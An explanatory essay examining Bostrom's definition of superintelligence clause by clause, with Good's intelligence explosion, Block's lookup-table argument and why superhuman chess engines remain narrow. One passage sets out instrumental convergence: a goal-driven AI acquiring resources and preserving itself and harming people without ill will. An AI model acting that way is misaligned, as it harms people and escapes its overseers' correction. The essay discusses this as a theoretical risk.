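# Superintelligence as a concept: Bostrom's definition, narrow superhuman systems, and what would count

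## Origins of the term and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. The term covers any hypothetical mind, including biological ones, but writers today mostly use it to mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), a superintelligent AI system. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out in a 1998 paper and reworded it in a 2014 book.

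Machines that are superhuman at one thing have existed for decades. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but can do nothing else. A superintelligence would presumably win at chess too, but it would also outdo people at proving theorems, designing engines, negotiating contracts and diagnosing patients. The word "superhuman" can describe both kinds of system, so the concept of superintelligence needs a careful definition.

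### Tasks, domains and human level

A cognitive task is one whose difficulty lies in thinking rather than in moving a body. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, a classification scheme from Google DeepMind, use the phrase for non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a human for help. They hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for general intelligence. They concede, however, that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge that some cognitive tasks demand, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a "general" intelligence that doesn't have to walk or handle objects is not very general. Excluding physical tasks limits the concept of superintelligence less than it might seem to, because designing a robot and planning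 its movements are both cognitive tasks, so a mind without hands could still surpass every human roboticist.

A domain is a class of cognitive problems, such as chess, theorem proving or negotiation, on which one can compare performances. These examples are activities, and no rule sets how finely to divide them. Psychologists tend to divide cognition by mental faculty instead, and recent schemes for measuring AI have followed them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on about a century of statistical work on test results, and gives each a tenth of the total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of ten, made up of eight basic faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, plus problem solving and social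 cognition, which draw on the other eight.

Whether one divides cognition into activities or faculties affects which weaknesses are visible. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. A list of activities would have no separate entry for memory storage, so the weakness would appear as scattered poor performance in any job that takes months to learn. Bostrom's own examples of fields (scientific creativity, general wisdom, social skills) fall somewhere between activities and faculties, and he does not give a full list of either.

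A narrow system performs well in one domain or a few, and a general system performs across a wide range of them. Morris and colleagues rate this breadth separately from performance, which helps because people often confuse being general with being clever. Their 2023 table classes Stockfish as narrow, at the highest level of performance. It classes the ChatGPT of that year as general but only one level above no AI, equal to an unskilled human or a little better. Superintelligence in this table is both general and better than every human. For most of the field's history, AI's successes were narrow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists chess, Go, shogi and protein structure prediction as tasks on which AI had convincingly passed humans, and describes a more recent trend towards general-purpose systems.

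Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The bar for AGI is much lower than the bar for superintelligence.

That definition relies on "human level", which has no agreed meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues mean the level of a well-educated adult, and explicitly exclude the pooled knowledge of all such adults. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues mean the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and measuring what share of them a system outperforms. According to *The Relativity of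 AGI* (2026), no such choice can yield a theoretical definition, because people differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and because there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the results.

This seems right as a point about formal theory, but it is a weaker objection to superintelligence than to AGI. A system far above the best humans in a domain is also above the median adult and the school-leaver, so it matters much less which human is chosen for the comparison. The missing list of tasks remains a problem for both concepts.

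The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, pointed out an odd consequence of defining "human level" as at least as good as a human at every mental skill. Skills improve at different rates, so by the time a machine's worst skill reached the human standard, many of the others would be far past it, and the first machine to qualify would look very superhuman. Genewein and colleagues expect the same of the first AGI, since existing models already exceed people in many respects. There may never be a machine that is level with humans at every skill, so the path from AGI to superintelligence probably does not start from parity.

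*AI Must Embrace Specialization* makes the more radical objection that human cognition is itself specialised and so cannot serve as a model of generality. Humans are clearly not general if the word means able to solve any problem. But the definition of superintelligence does not depend on that meaning. It compares a system with humans across the domains that interest us, and this comparison makes sense even if those domains are only a small part of all possible problems.

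### A working sense of intelligence

So far, "intelligence" has meant little more than good performance. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it more precisely as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions would bring about a given result. For example, an engineer building a bridge over a river has to predict floods, plan the order of the work and choose a design that will stand. Intelligence in this sense is how well the engineer does those things, regardless of whether the bridge should be built.

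Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the richer sense that some philosophers prefer, and illustrates the difference with a character from Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is. But if the man is superb at arranging his life so that every painful appointment falls on a Tuesday, he is highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

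A review of the 2014 book, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), objected that Bostrom never defines intelligence there, although he defines superintelligence as outperforming humans. The complaint is reasonable, but the definition is still usable, because one can establish that a system proves harder theorems than any mathematician without first settling what intelligence is. Morris and colleagues apply the same principle to AGI, judging a system by what it can do, whatever the mechanism. A system could therefore qualify without thinking like a human or being conscious. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom likewise leaves open whether a superintelligence would have experiences.

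The working sense is still useful, because it gives a reason to expect an agent that is able in one domain to be able in others. Predicting a rival's reaction and planning around it helps in business, in war and in laboratory politics. The working sense fits some other domains less well. Writing a good poem counts as means-ends reasoning only if the poem is the end and the words are the means, which is a strained description of what poets do. Bostrom also allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain. Skill at planning is therefore a rough guide to what superintelligence would consist in, and the definition rests on performance.

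### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is older than its current name. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition already includes two of the main parts of the modern concept, a large margin over humans ("far surpass") and total breadth ("all").

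Good argued from the definition that because an ultraintelligent machine surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control.

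The argument relies on only a small part of the definition. Machine design is the only activity that drives the loop, so a system that was superhuman at designing machines and hopeless at everything else might set it off. The argument also assumes something outside the definition, that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that training runs, experiments and new hardware would still take time, energy and money even if AI did all the research, and that good ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

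Good opened the abstract of his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, whereas many later writers have feared that such a machine would threaten human survival. He guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which fits how AI later developed. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century.

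The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word "superintelligence" in passing in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which quotes Good's passage at length, but he did not define it. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This definition is slightly easier to satisfy than Good's, because "practically every" allows exceptions that Good's "all" rules out. It is also broader, because an intellect need not be a machine.

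The definition takes up only the opening of that paper. Most of the rest is an estimate of when computers would have enough raw power to match the human brain. Bostrom estimated the brain's speed at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. From the growth in processor speed, he projected that the fastest computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) brought the concept to far more readers, and its version of the definition replaced "fields" with "domains of interest".

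### Claims that the definition leaves open

The definition of superintelligence does not imply that it is near, that it would arrive through an intelligence explosion, or that it would be hostile, though each of these claims may be true. Readers often take them to be part of the concept's meaning because the concept developed alongside forecasts and warnings.

The definition of superintelligence does not depend on when, or whether, it arrives. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good had thought likely, but that did not make his definition wrong. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that his paper had made a case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it, and that he personally put the chance below 50%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible and someone who expects it next year must mean the same thing by the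 word to disagree.

The intelligence explosion is likewise a theory about how superintelligence might come about. A system that met the standard after fifty years of gradual engineering would be just as superintelligent as one that met it within days. In a separate section of the 1998 paper, Bostrom argues that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would be rapid, partly because AIs could help build better AIs, processors would get faster, and skills could be copied easily from one machine to another. The 2014 book covers the paths to superintelligence, its forms, and the speed of an intelligence explosion in three separate chapters. Genewein and colleagues treat AI that improves AI as one of four possible routes, along with continued growth in computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of AI agents that are collectively more capable than their members.

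Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't include hostility, though he is known for warning about it. In *The Superintelligent Will* he defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is right, great intelligence guarantees neither malice nor kindness. Bostrom worries because of a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that a very wide range of goals would give an agent reason to preserve itself and to acquire resources and better technology. The sand-counting AI might then harm people without bearing them any ill will. One can reject this argument and still accept the definition.

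Superintelligence also does not mean unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues stress that a system could far exceed human intelligence and still be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate, because physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations limit every mind.

Writers on catastrophic risk need the concept of superintelligence because they worry about a system that outthinks people at planning, persuasion and technology together. People could refuse to cooperate with a system that planned well but could not persuade anyone, and a persuasive system that did not understand technology would still depend on human engineers. Their arguments concern a system with no such weakness for humans to exploit, which excludes the chess engine Stockfish, however well it plays.

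## Bostrom's definition, clause by clause

Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times, and the wordings differ enough to change what qualifies. The earliest definition compared here is from his 1998 paper. He gave another in a short 2009 essay answering the website Edge's question for that year, "What will change everything?" His 2014 book has two versions, one near the start of the second chapter and a restatement in the third.

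| Text | What kind of thing | How far above | Above whom | Across what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 paper | "an intellect" | "much smarter" | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" |
| 2009 essay | "a general intelligence" | "vastly outperforms" | "the best human brains" | "every significant cognitive domain" |
| 2014 book, chapter 2 | "any intellect" | "greatly exceeds" | "humans" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
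| 2014 book, chapter 3 | "intellects" | "greatly outperform" | "the best current human minds" | "many very general cognitive domains" |

### How the wording changed

Chapter 2 compares the machine with "humans". Taken literally, that could include a machine that is far better than ordinary people at medicine, law and physics but worse than any competent doctor, lawyer or physicist. The 1998 wording excludes such a machine, and Bostrom probably did not mean to include it here. He introduces the chapter 3 version with "As previously indicated", so he evidently thought he was repeating himself. "Humans" is most sensibly read as the best humans, although other writers have chosen other comparison groups.

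The word "current" in chapter 3 makes today's best human minds the standard for superintelligence, even if humans later become more intelligent. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom lists genetic selection and genetic engineering among the ways people might raise their own intelligence. If they did so for several generations, the best human minds of 2150 might be far better than today's. A machine that qualifies now would still be a superintelligence then, whereas it could lose that status under a standard that rose with human ability, even if it performed as well as before. The enhanced humans might also count as superintelligences.

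The requirement of breadth loosened over time. The 2009 version drops the exceptions that "practically every" allowed, but it counts only significant domains. Chapter 2 allows exceptions and also limits which domains count. Chapter 3 is looser still, because "many" domains can be far fewer than nearly all of them. A machine that outclasses everyone at science, engineering and military strategy but has very poor social skills could satisfy the chapter 3 wording, though it would fail the 1998 definition, which names social skills as a required field.

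In a public lecture, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) explains that the chapter 3 version needs "many domains" to exclude narrow programs such as chess engines. A fairly weak requirement would be enough to exclude them. But Bostrom begins chapter 3 by saying that the profound issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for humans across the board, which the socially hopeless machine could not do. It seems best to treat the chapter 2 version as the definition and the chapter 3 version as a loose paraphrase.

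Bostrom also dropped his examples of what a superintelligence must be good at from the 2014 definition. The three examples from 1998 had returned almost unchanged in 2009, when he explained that by "intelligence" he meant "the panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. In the 2014 book, wisdom no longer seems to be necessary. Bostrom describes an organisation that can invent most kinds of technology and run most kinds of business, but neglects some risk to its own existence and collapses. He is willing to call it a superintelligence if it is capable enough, even though it gets a few of the most important things wrong. Under the 1998 wording, its lack of wisdom would count against it.

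This changes the concept. The change is probably useful because someone who fears that a very capable system might do something disastrously foolish needs a definition that allows for such a system.

### "Intellect"

Some things that outperform people are plainly not intellects. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the examples of an abacus, a slide rule and a computer, each of which can calculate faster and more accurately than a person but is "just a device used by humans". A calculator might not count as an intellect because it can do only arithmetic or because it is a tool, and the remark does not separate these two reasons.

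A calculator fails to qualify as a superintelligence because it is narrow, not because it is a tool. Imagine an equally passive device that can handle any subject. It answers any question better than the leading specialist in the field, then sits idle until somebody asks another. This device would still be a superintelligence. A brilliant adviser who speaks only when consulted is still brilliant, and it would be strange to apply a different rule to machines.

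The word "intellect" may also imply that a superintelligence has to be a single mind. Bostrom used it that way in 1998 to exclude companies and the scientific community, but in his 2014 book he allowed that a sufficiently capable group could count.

### "Greatly exceeds"

Bostrom's definition requires that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance, so a small lead is not enough. A machine that proved slightly harder theorems than the best mathematician, drafted slightly better contracts than the best lawyer, and had a similar lead in every other profession would transform the economy, but it would not meet this requirement. Bostrom gives no figure for the margin.

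As worded, Bostrom's definition applies the margin to each domain separately, with the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows. A system with an enormous lead in mathematics and a tiny one everywhere else therefore fails, however good its average is. Some formal measures let very good results on some tasks make up for bad results on others. The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues discuss, does this because it is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks.

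There are also domains where no mind could meet the requirement. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could only match that adult. The definition can accommodate one such game, but if human experts were already close to the best possible performance on many important tasks, superintelligence would be impossible under a strict reading.

### "Cognitive performance"

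A literal reading of "performance" oddly excludes a machine that could quickly surpass human experts but hasn't studied anything yet. Suppose a computer that has never seen a legal text drafts a will worse than a first-year law student would. After an hour of study in a law library, it is better at law than every living lawyer. It could do the same with medicine, history or accountancy. Before that first hour, though, it performs badly in nearly every domain, so it doesn't meet the definition.

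That seems unhelpful, since anyone dealing with the machine would want to know what it could learn to do within hours. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom describes general intelligence as including "an effective ability to learn", along with common sense, reasoning and planning. A fairer test would let the machine first study the materials from which human professionals learn. But this allowance needs a limit, because if engineers had to rebuild the machine for each new subject, they would deserve much of the credit for its performance.

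Given what Bostrom included under intelligence in 2009, "cognitive" covers judging the mood of a group and inventing a story as well as solving equations. It does not cover computing speed as such, though a faster processor may help a system perform better.

### "Virtually all"

The word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition is easy to overlook. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whose 2016 review complained that Bostrom never defines intelligence, takes superintelligence to mean outperforming humans in every intelligent capability they have, and suggests that this may be impossible. On his account, human emotional intelligence may result from how slowly people communicate. People can think far more than they can say, so they have to guess what is going on in each other's minds. A machine that exchanges data very quickly might never develop that ability unless its builders limited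 its communication in the same way.

The argument would not rule out superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. A single missing ability might fall within the exceptions the definition allows. The definition also concerns performance, so a machine would not have to empathize the way people do. It would only have to predict and respond to emotions better than people can, and it might learn to do so by a different method.

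In an endnote to the book, Bostrom says he would still call a very fast system a superintelligence if it could do everything a human can except dance a mazurka, because he is interested in core cognitive abilities with economic or strategic significance. The mazurka is an easy exception to allow, since dancing is largely physical and almost nothing else depends on it.

Humour is harder. A system might be superb at everything else and yet unable to write a decent joke. Comedy has some economic value, but a mind that could cure diseases and outmanoeuvre governments would surely not lose its claim to the title because its jokes fell flat. (The standard has not always been high. Bostrom mentions an early program whose puns entertained children, one of which involved crossing an optic with a mental object to get an "eye-dea".)

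It would be much worse if the system could not recognise other people's jokes. It would take sarcastic promises at face value, misjudge who was friendly or hostile, and miss much of what people say to each other in politics and in love, so it would also be bad at negotiation and persuasion. Whether humour is a tolerable exception therefore depends on how many other abilities rely on it. By the same reasoning, a system that was superhuman at everything except planning more than a week ahead would not qualify, even if planning were only one of a thousand listed domains.

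### "Of interest"

The words "of interest" exclude pointless tasks, such as sorting photographs of gravel by the number of stones or recalling the four-hundredth symbol of a random string. There are infinitely many such tasks, so a machine that was good at nothing else could still beat humans in a majority of all possible domains, but it would not qualify as a superintelligence. The words also keep a real superintelligence from being disqualified because people are better at some pointless task.

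Bostrom's definition does not specify whose interest counts. His endnote about the mazurka suggests that the relevant domains are those of economic and strategic importance, and his later explanation of why zebrafish intelligence is of lower quality than ours refers to tasks that are relevant to humans. Genewein and colleagues specify human interest in their own definition, which requires superhuman ability across virtually all "domains of human interest and activity". This is broader than Bostrom's endnote because it includes domains such as poetry, which clearly interests humans but has little strategic importance. A system that surpassed everyone at science but wrote worse poetry than any human would therefore come closer to meeting Bostrom's definition than theirs.

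Interests also change. Finding the prime factors of very large numbers was mainly a pastime for mathematicians until the 1970s, when cryptographers built codes whose security depends on the problem being hard. A machine that was very good at factoring would then have excelled in one more domain of interest, though its abilities had not changed. Superintelligence therefore depends partly on what people care about, so two societies could reasonably disagree about whether the same machine qualified. They would disagree little about a machine that was far ahead of humans in nearly everything, which is the kind Bostrom had in mind.

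### Makeup, consciousness and goals

In 1998, Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might be a digital computer, a network of computers, or "cultured cortical tissue", meaning brain cells grown in a laboratory. The definition in his 2014 book also leaves the physical form open. There he considers computer emulations of individual human brains and people selected as embryos for intelligence, though he expects biological methods to produce only relatively weak forms of superintelligence.

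The book also takes no position on whether a superintelligence would have qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee. Bostrom grants that this might matter greatly for some moral questions. If a superintelligence could suffer, there might be limits on what people could rightly do to it. But he thinks one can study what would bring superintelligence about, and what it would then do, without a theory of consciousness. In an endnote, he also sets aside whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning that its thoughts would really be about something. The philosopher John Searle denies that running a program could be enough for this. Bostrom disagrees but considers the dispute irrelevant to the book.

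The definition would remain neutral about consciousness even if consciousness turned out to be useful. Perhaps nobody can write a great novel about grief without having felt some. An unconscious machine would then write worse novels than people do, and that poor performance would count against it without a separate clause about experience.

The definition also does not mention goals or independent action. A device that answers questions and then sits idle would meet it, as would a system that ran its own laboratories for decades without consulting anyone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades competing definitions of AGI, gives performance-based definitions a low mark for a similar omission. They do not address autonomy, so it is unclear whether a system that performs well when prompted would qualify.

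The criticism also applies, in part, to superintelligence. Running a company and commanding an army are domains of interest, and a system that needed a new instruction every few minutes would do them badly. Breadth therefore requires some ability to carry out long projects without supervision, but no inclination to start them, since a system could be able to run a company for ten years and do so only when asked.

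Lawrence would add a condition on goals. He argues that a machine with one simple final goal would not be a superintelligence, because even the simplest human balances many conflicting aims, so the machine would underperform humans in some critical respect. But having complicated goals is not itself a kind of performance. A machine whose only final goal was to count grains of sand might still understand human ambivalence well enough to write about it better than any novelist, if doing so helped it count more sand. Lawrence may be right that no such machine could exist in practice, but that would be a discovery about how minds work and would not follow from the meaning of "superintelligence".

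### Is performance enough?

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument against judging intelligence by performance alone. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

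Block's argument bears on the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block later called this a behaviourist definition of intelligence, meaning one based only on outward behaviour. Bostrom's definition does not require a superintelligence to pass for human, and its answers might well be too good for that. But his definition is also based on performance, so Block's argument is a problem for it too.

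Block imagines a team of programmers who write out every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. When a judge types an opening line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the second line. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, prints the fourth, and continues this way until the hour is up. Its side of the conversation is as intelligent as the programmers could make it. Yet the machine only looks up its replies, and Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster.

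Nobody could build this machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ different hundred-word conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Bostrom describes a similar problem with proving theorems by trying every combination of steps. In a simple system with five axioms and one rule, finding a five-line proof this way means checking 3,125 combinations, while a fifty-line proof means checking about 9 × 10³⁴. Real systems with a wide range of abilities must therefore do something cleverer than look up or try every answer, so broad performance on unfamiliar problems is good evidence of more than lookup. This does not refute Block, who needed only a machine that was possible in principle.

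Applying the example to superintelligence also raises a problem, because the programmers can store only answers they can work out. To fill the table with answers far beyond human ability in nearly every field, they would probably need the help of a superintelligence. If one filled the table and then switched itself off, the table would still perform far above human level in virtually all domains of interest. Whether the table is a superintelligence depends on whether a table can be an "intellect", which Bostrom's definition does not settle. Most people would probably credit the mind that filled it. For Bostrom's purposes the distinction may not matter, because acting on the table's answers would have the same consequences as acting on that mind's answers.

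*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. This could be right, since a table the programmers finished last year would contain no sensible answer to a question about this morning's news. If every such machine would eventually fail in some such way, a demanding enough performance test would detect it, and a definition based on performance would need no extra condition.

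Wilks complains that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, did not understand the documents it searched, and that it won largely because it could press the button faster than its human opponents could. He thinks any superintelligence would have to understand what it read, and he is probably right. But we can disqualify Watson by its performance, without looking at how it worked, because it could name a treaty but could not have advised anyone on whether to sign it.

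*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a practical reason for looking only at capabilities. An AI might do first-rate research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, using methods unlike theirs. People could object that it was not truly intelligent, and they might be right on some definitions, but its effect on the world would be just as great. This is a good argument for anyone mainly concerned with what a superintelligence would do, but it is less persuasive for someone asking whether the machine deserves admiration or has a mind, which Bostrom's definition was not meant to answer.

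### The charge of vagueness

Bostrom acknowledges that the definition is inexact. He calls it tentative in chapter 2, and the *Superintelligence Reading Group* told its members that later chapters would clear up the vagueness. In chapter 3 he describes the restated version as "still quite vague", then divides superintelligence into several forms, whose definitions contain more vague words such as "vastly" and "much". He says he will trust the reader to interpret one of these definitions sensibly.

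Lawrence complains that Bostrom's argument suffers because the book does not define intelligence. He compares intelligence with precision in engineering. A machinist can state how far a part may deviate from its design, and so can say exactly what it means for one lathe to be more precise than another, or for precision to reach a physical limit. Without a similar definition of intelligence, he argues, Bostrom can appeal to different facets of it at different points and combine them into frightening scenarios.

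Bostrom explained elsewhere what he meant by intelligence, but his explanations differ. The "panoply" of 2009 includes wisdom and social intuition, while *The Superintelligent Will* uses the word for prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent could be very good at those three and have very little wisdom or social intuition. So Lawrence has a point about the book's larger argument, because a conclusion about excellent planners does not automatically apply to minds that are excellent at everything. The definition of superintelligence is less vulnerable to this objection, since it is based on performance and does not contain the word "intelligence".

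According to Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, the philosopher David Chalmers defended the prediction that machines will improve themselves until they far surpass humans. Chalmers argued that this could happen even if intelligence is a jumble of separate abilities, provided that technology can keep improving some of the important ones. The prediction therefore doesn't require a precise concept of intelligence. But his argument doesn't make the concept of superintelligence more precise, since a machine that kept improving only some of its abilities might never surpass people in virtually all domains.

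The better defence of the definition is that vague words can still sort clear cases. "Tall" has no exact threshold, but a man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half metres is not. Similarly, a chess program is clearly not a superintelligence, while a system that made more progress in a month than all the world's specialists had made in a century, in medicine, physics, law, economics and nearly everything else, clearly would be. Bostrom wrote mainly about systems of the second kind, for which the exact threshold hardly matters.

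*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* takes this defence further with two examples. Humans have received seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past thirty years and chimpanzees none, so the two species really do differ, even if nobody can define how. And a person caught in a forest fire will burn even if they know no chemistry. Both examples are fair replies to someone who thinks that an undefined danger cannot be real. But both are clear cases, so they don't help with borderline ones, such as whether a smouldering heap of leaves counts as a fire.

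An inspector of AI systems would also have trouble applying Bostrom's definition, because it specifies neither a list of tasks nor a score that counts as success. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that performance-based definitions of AGI lack such a score too. Two people could agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it was a superintelligence, because one of them counted poetry among the tasks or expected a larger margin. Someone has to supply these details before anyone can apply the definition to a borderline case, and the same paper notes that this is usually the party making the claim. A company that wanted to announce a superintelligence could choose the domains in which its own system did best.

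## Why a superhuman chess program falls short

Just after defining superintelligence in his 2014 book, Bostrom gives an example of something that does not qualify. Deep Fritz, a commercial chess program that beat the reigning world champion in 2006, is not a superintelligence because it is smart only at chess. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.
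2. Deep Fritz exceeds human performance in only one domain, chess.
3. Therefore Deep Fritz is not a superintelligence.

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, and Fritz does so only in chess. It cannot even add up a bill. Fritz would therefore fall short however much better it became at chess. The same is true of a program that plays draughts perfectly. As Bostrom recounts, Jonathan Schaeffer and his team solved draughts by combining search with a database of 39 trillion endgame positions. Their program always makes the best possible move, so no player can ever surpass it, but it outperforms humans only at draughts.

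Fritz does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence because it beats people at chess but loses to them at everything else. This argument does not show that Fritz is less intelligent than a person, and it does not depend on ranking narrow systems below people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common framework that does rank them this way, treating narrow systems as subhuman even when they excel at their tasks and placing AGI at about human level, with superintelligence above it.

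### How large the lead is

Elo ratings make one chess player's lead over another unusually easy to measure. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a 200-point lead raises it to about 0.76.

Chess programs' lead over the best humans was small at first. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996 and narrowly lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary desktop computer, beat Vladimir Kramnik more clearly in 2006, although Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives today's Stockfish a rating of 3700, compared with Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882.

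| Contest | Result or ratings | Machine's score | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | 58% | about 60 |
| Deep Fritz v. Kramnik, 2006 | 4–2 | 67% | about 120 |
| Stockfish v. Carlsen at his peak (hypothetical) | 3700 v. 2882 | 99% expected | 818 |

The leads in the first two rows come from applying the formula in reverse to the match results, and six games are too few for a precise estimate. In the third row, Carlsen could expect to score slightly less than one point in a hundred games, most likely from two draws.

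The 818-point gap is also rough, because Elo ratings predict results only among players who regularly face each other, directly or through shared opponents, but engines mostly play other engines. If someone added 500 points to every engine's rating, the predictions for games between engines would stay the same, but Stockfish's apparent lead over Carlsen would grow by 500 points. An engine's strength also depends on its hardware and on how long it has to think.

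Handicap games give some evidence of the lead without comparing the two sets of ratings. According to the same post, the engine Komodo beat grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 despite starting two pawns down, and Stockfish is stronger than Komodo. The lead is clearly enormous, even if it is not exactly 818 points.

### Winning without general intelligence

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Bostrom thinks it was perhaps not unreasonable to expect grandmaster chess to require a high degree of general intelligence, since a great player might need to learn abstract concepts, make flexible plans, reason logically and imagine what the opponent is thinking.

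Deep Blue won by a different method, which the university lecture *Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?* explains in simplified form. Deep Blue considered its possible moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, and so on. A program of this kind stops after a certain number of moves and scores each resulting position. The scoring formula counts the pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns, and adjusts for factors such as the king's safety. The program then works backwards through the moves, assuming that each side will choose its best move, and plays the one that leads to the best score.

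A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. Programmers reduce this number with alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it skips the other replies. If it looks at the best moves first, it needs to score only about 86,000 final positions to reach the same decision. Deep Blue also used special chips to examine up to 200 million positions a second. A chess program does not have to search to the end of the game, because a rough score partway through is good enough, whereas exhaustive search is hopeless for long mathematical proofs.

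None of this requires understanding anything except chess, and the scoring formula is useless for anything else. Yet Kasparov, perhaps the best-qualified judge alive, said he saw glimpses of real intelligence and creativity in some of the computer's moves.

Superhuman chess does not show that a machine has general ability, because the machine may have only the ability its builders gave it. Inferring general ability from chess skill usually works for people, since almost every human grandmaster can also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new card game. The brain that learned chess came with those abilities. To infer general intelligence from one of a machine's feats, we would have to know that no special-purpose method could achieve the same thing, and it is hard to tell whether such a method exists until somebody finds one. The same caution applies to the mathematical results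 that AI systems produced in 2026.

Understanding language may be better evidence of general ability than playing chess. Bostrom reports a common view that language understanding is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine that understood language as well as an adult could also do everything else people can do, or would be a short step away. People once made similar claims about chess, which is a reason to be suspicious of this one. Still, the ChatGPT of 2023 combined fluent language with a range of other abilities, and Morris and colleagues classed it as general, though its performance was not high in all of them.

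Good's definition already required superiority in all intellectual activities in 1965, thirty-two years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so Fritz does not fall short because people raised the standard after chess programs succeeded. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", which may explain why chess programs no longer impress us.

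### Broad methods and narrow systems

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, looks like a more general chess player. It starts with only the rules of a game and plays against itself, while a neural network learns which moves are promising and which positions are good. The same algorithm learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. After about nine hours of chess training, it played a thousand games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

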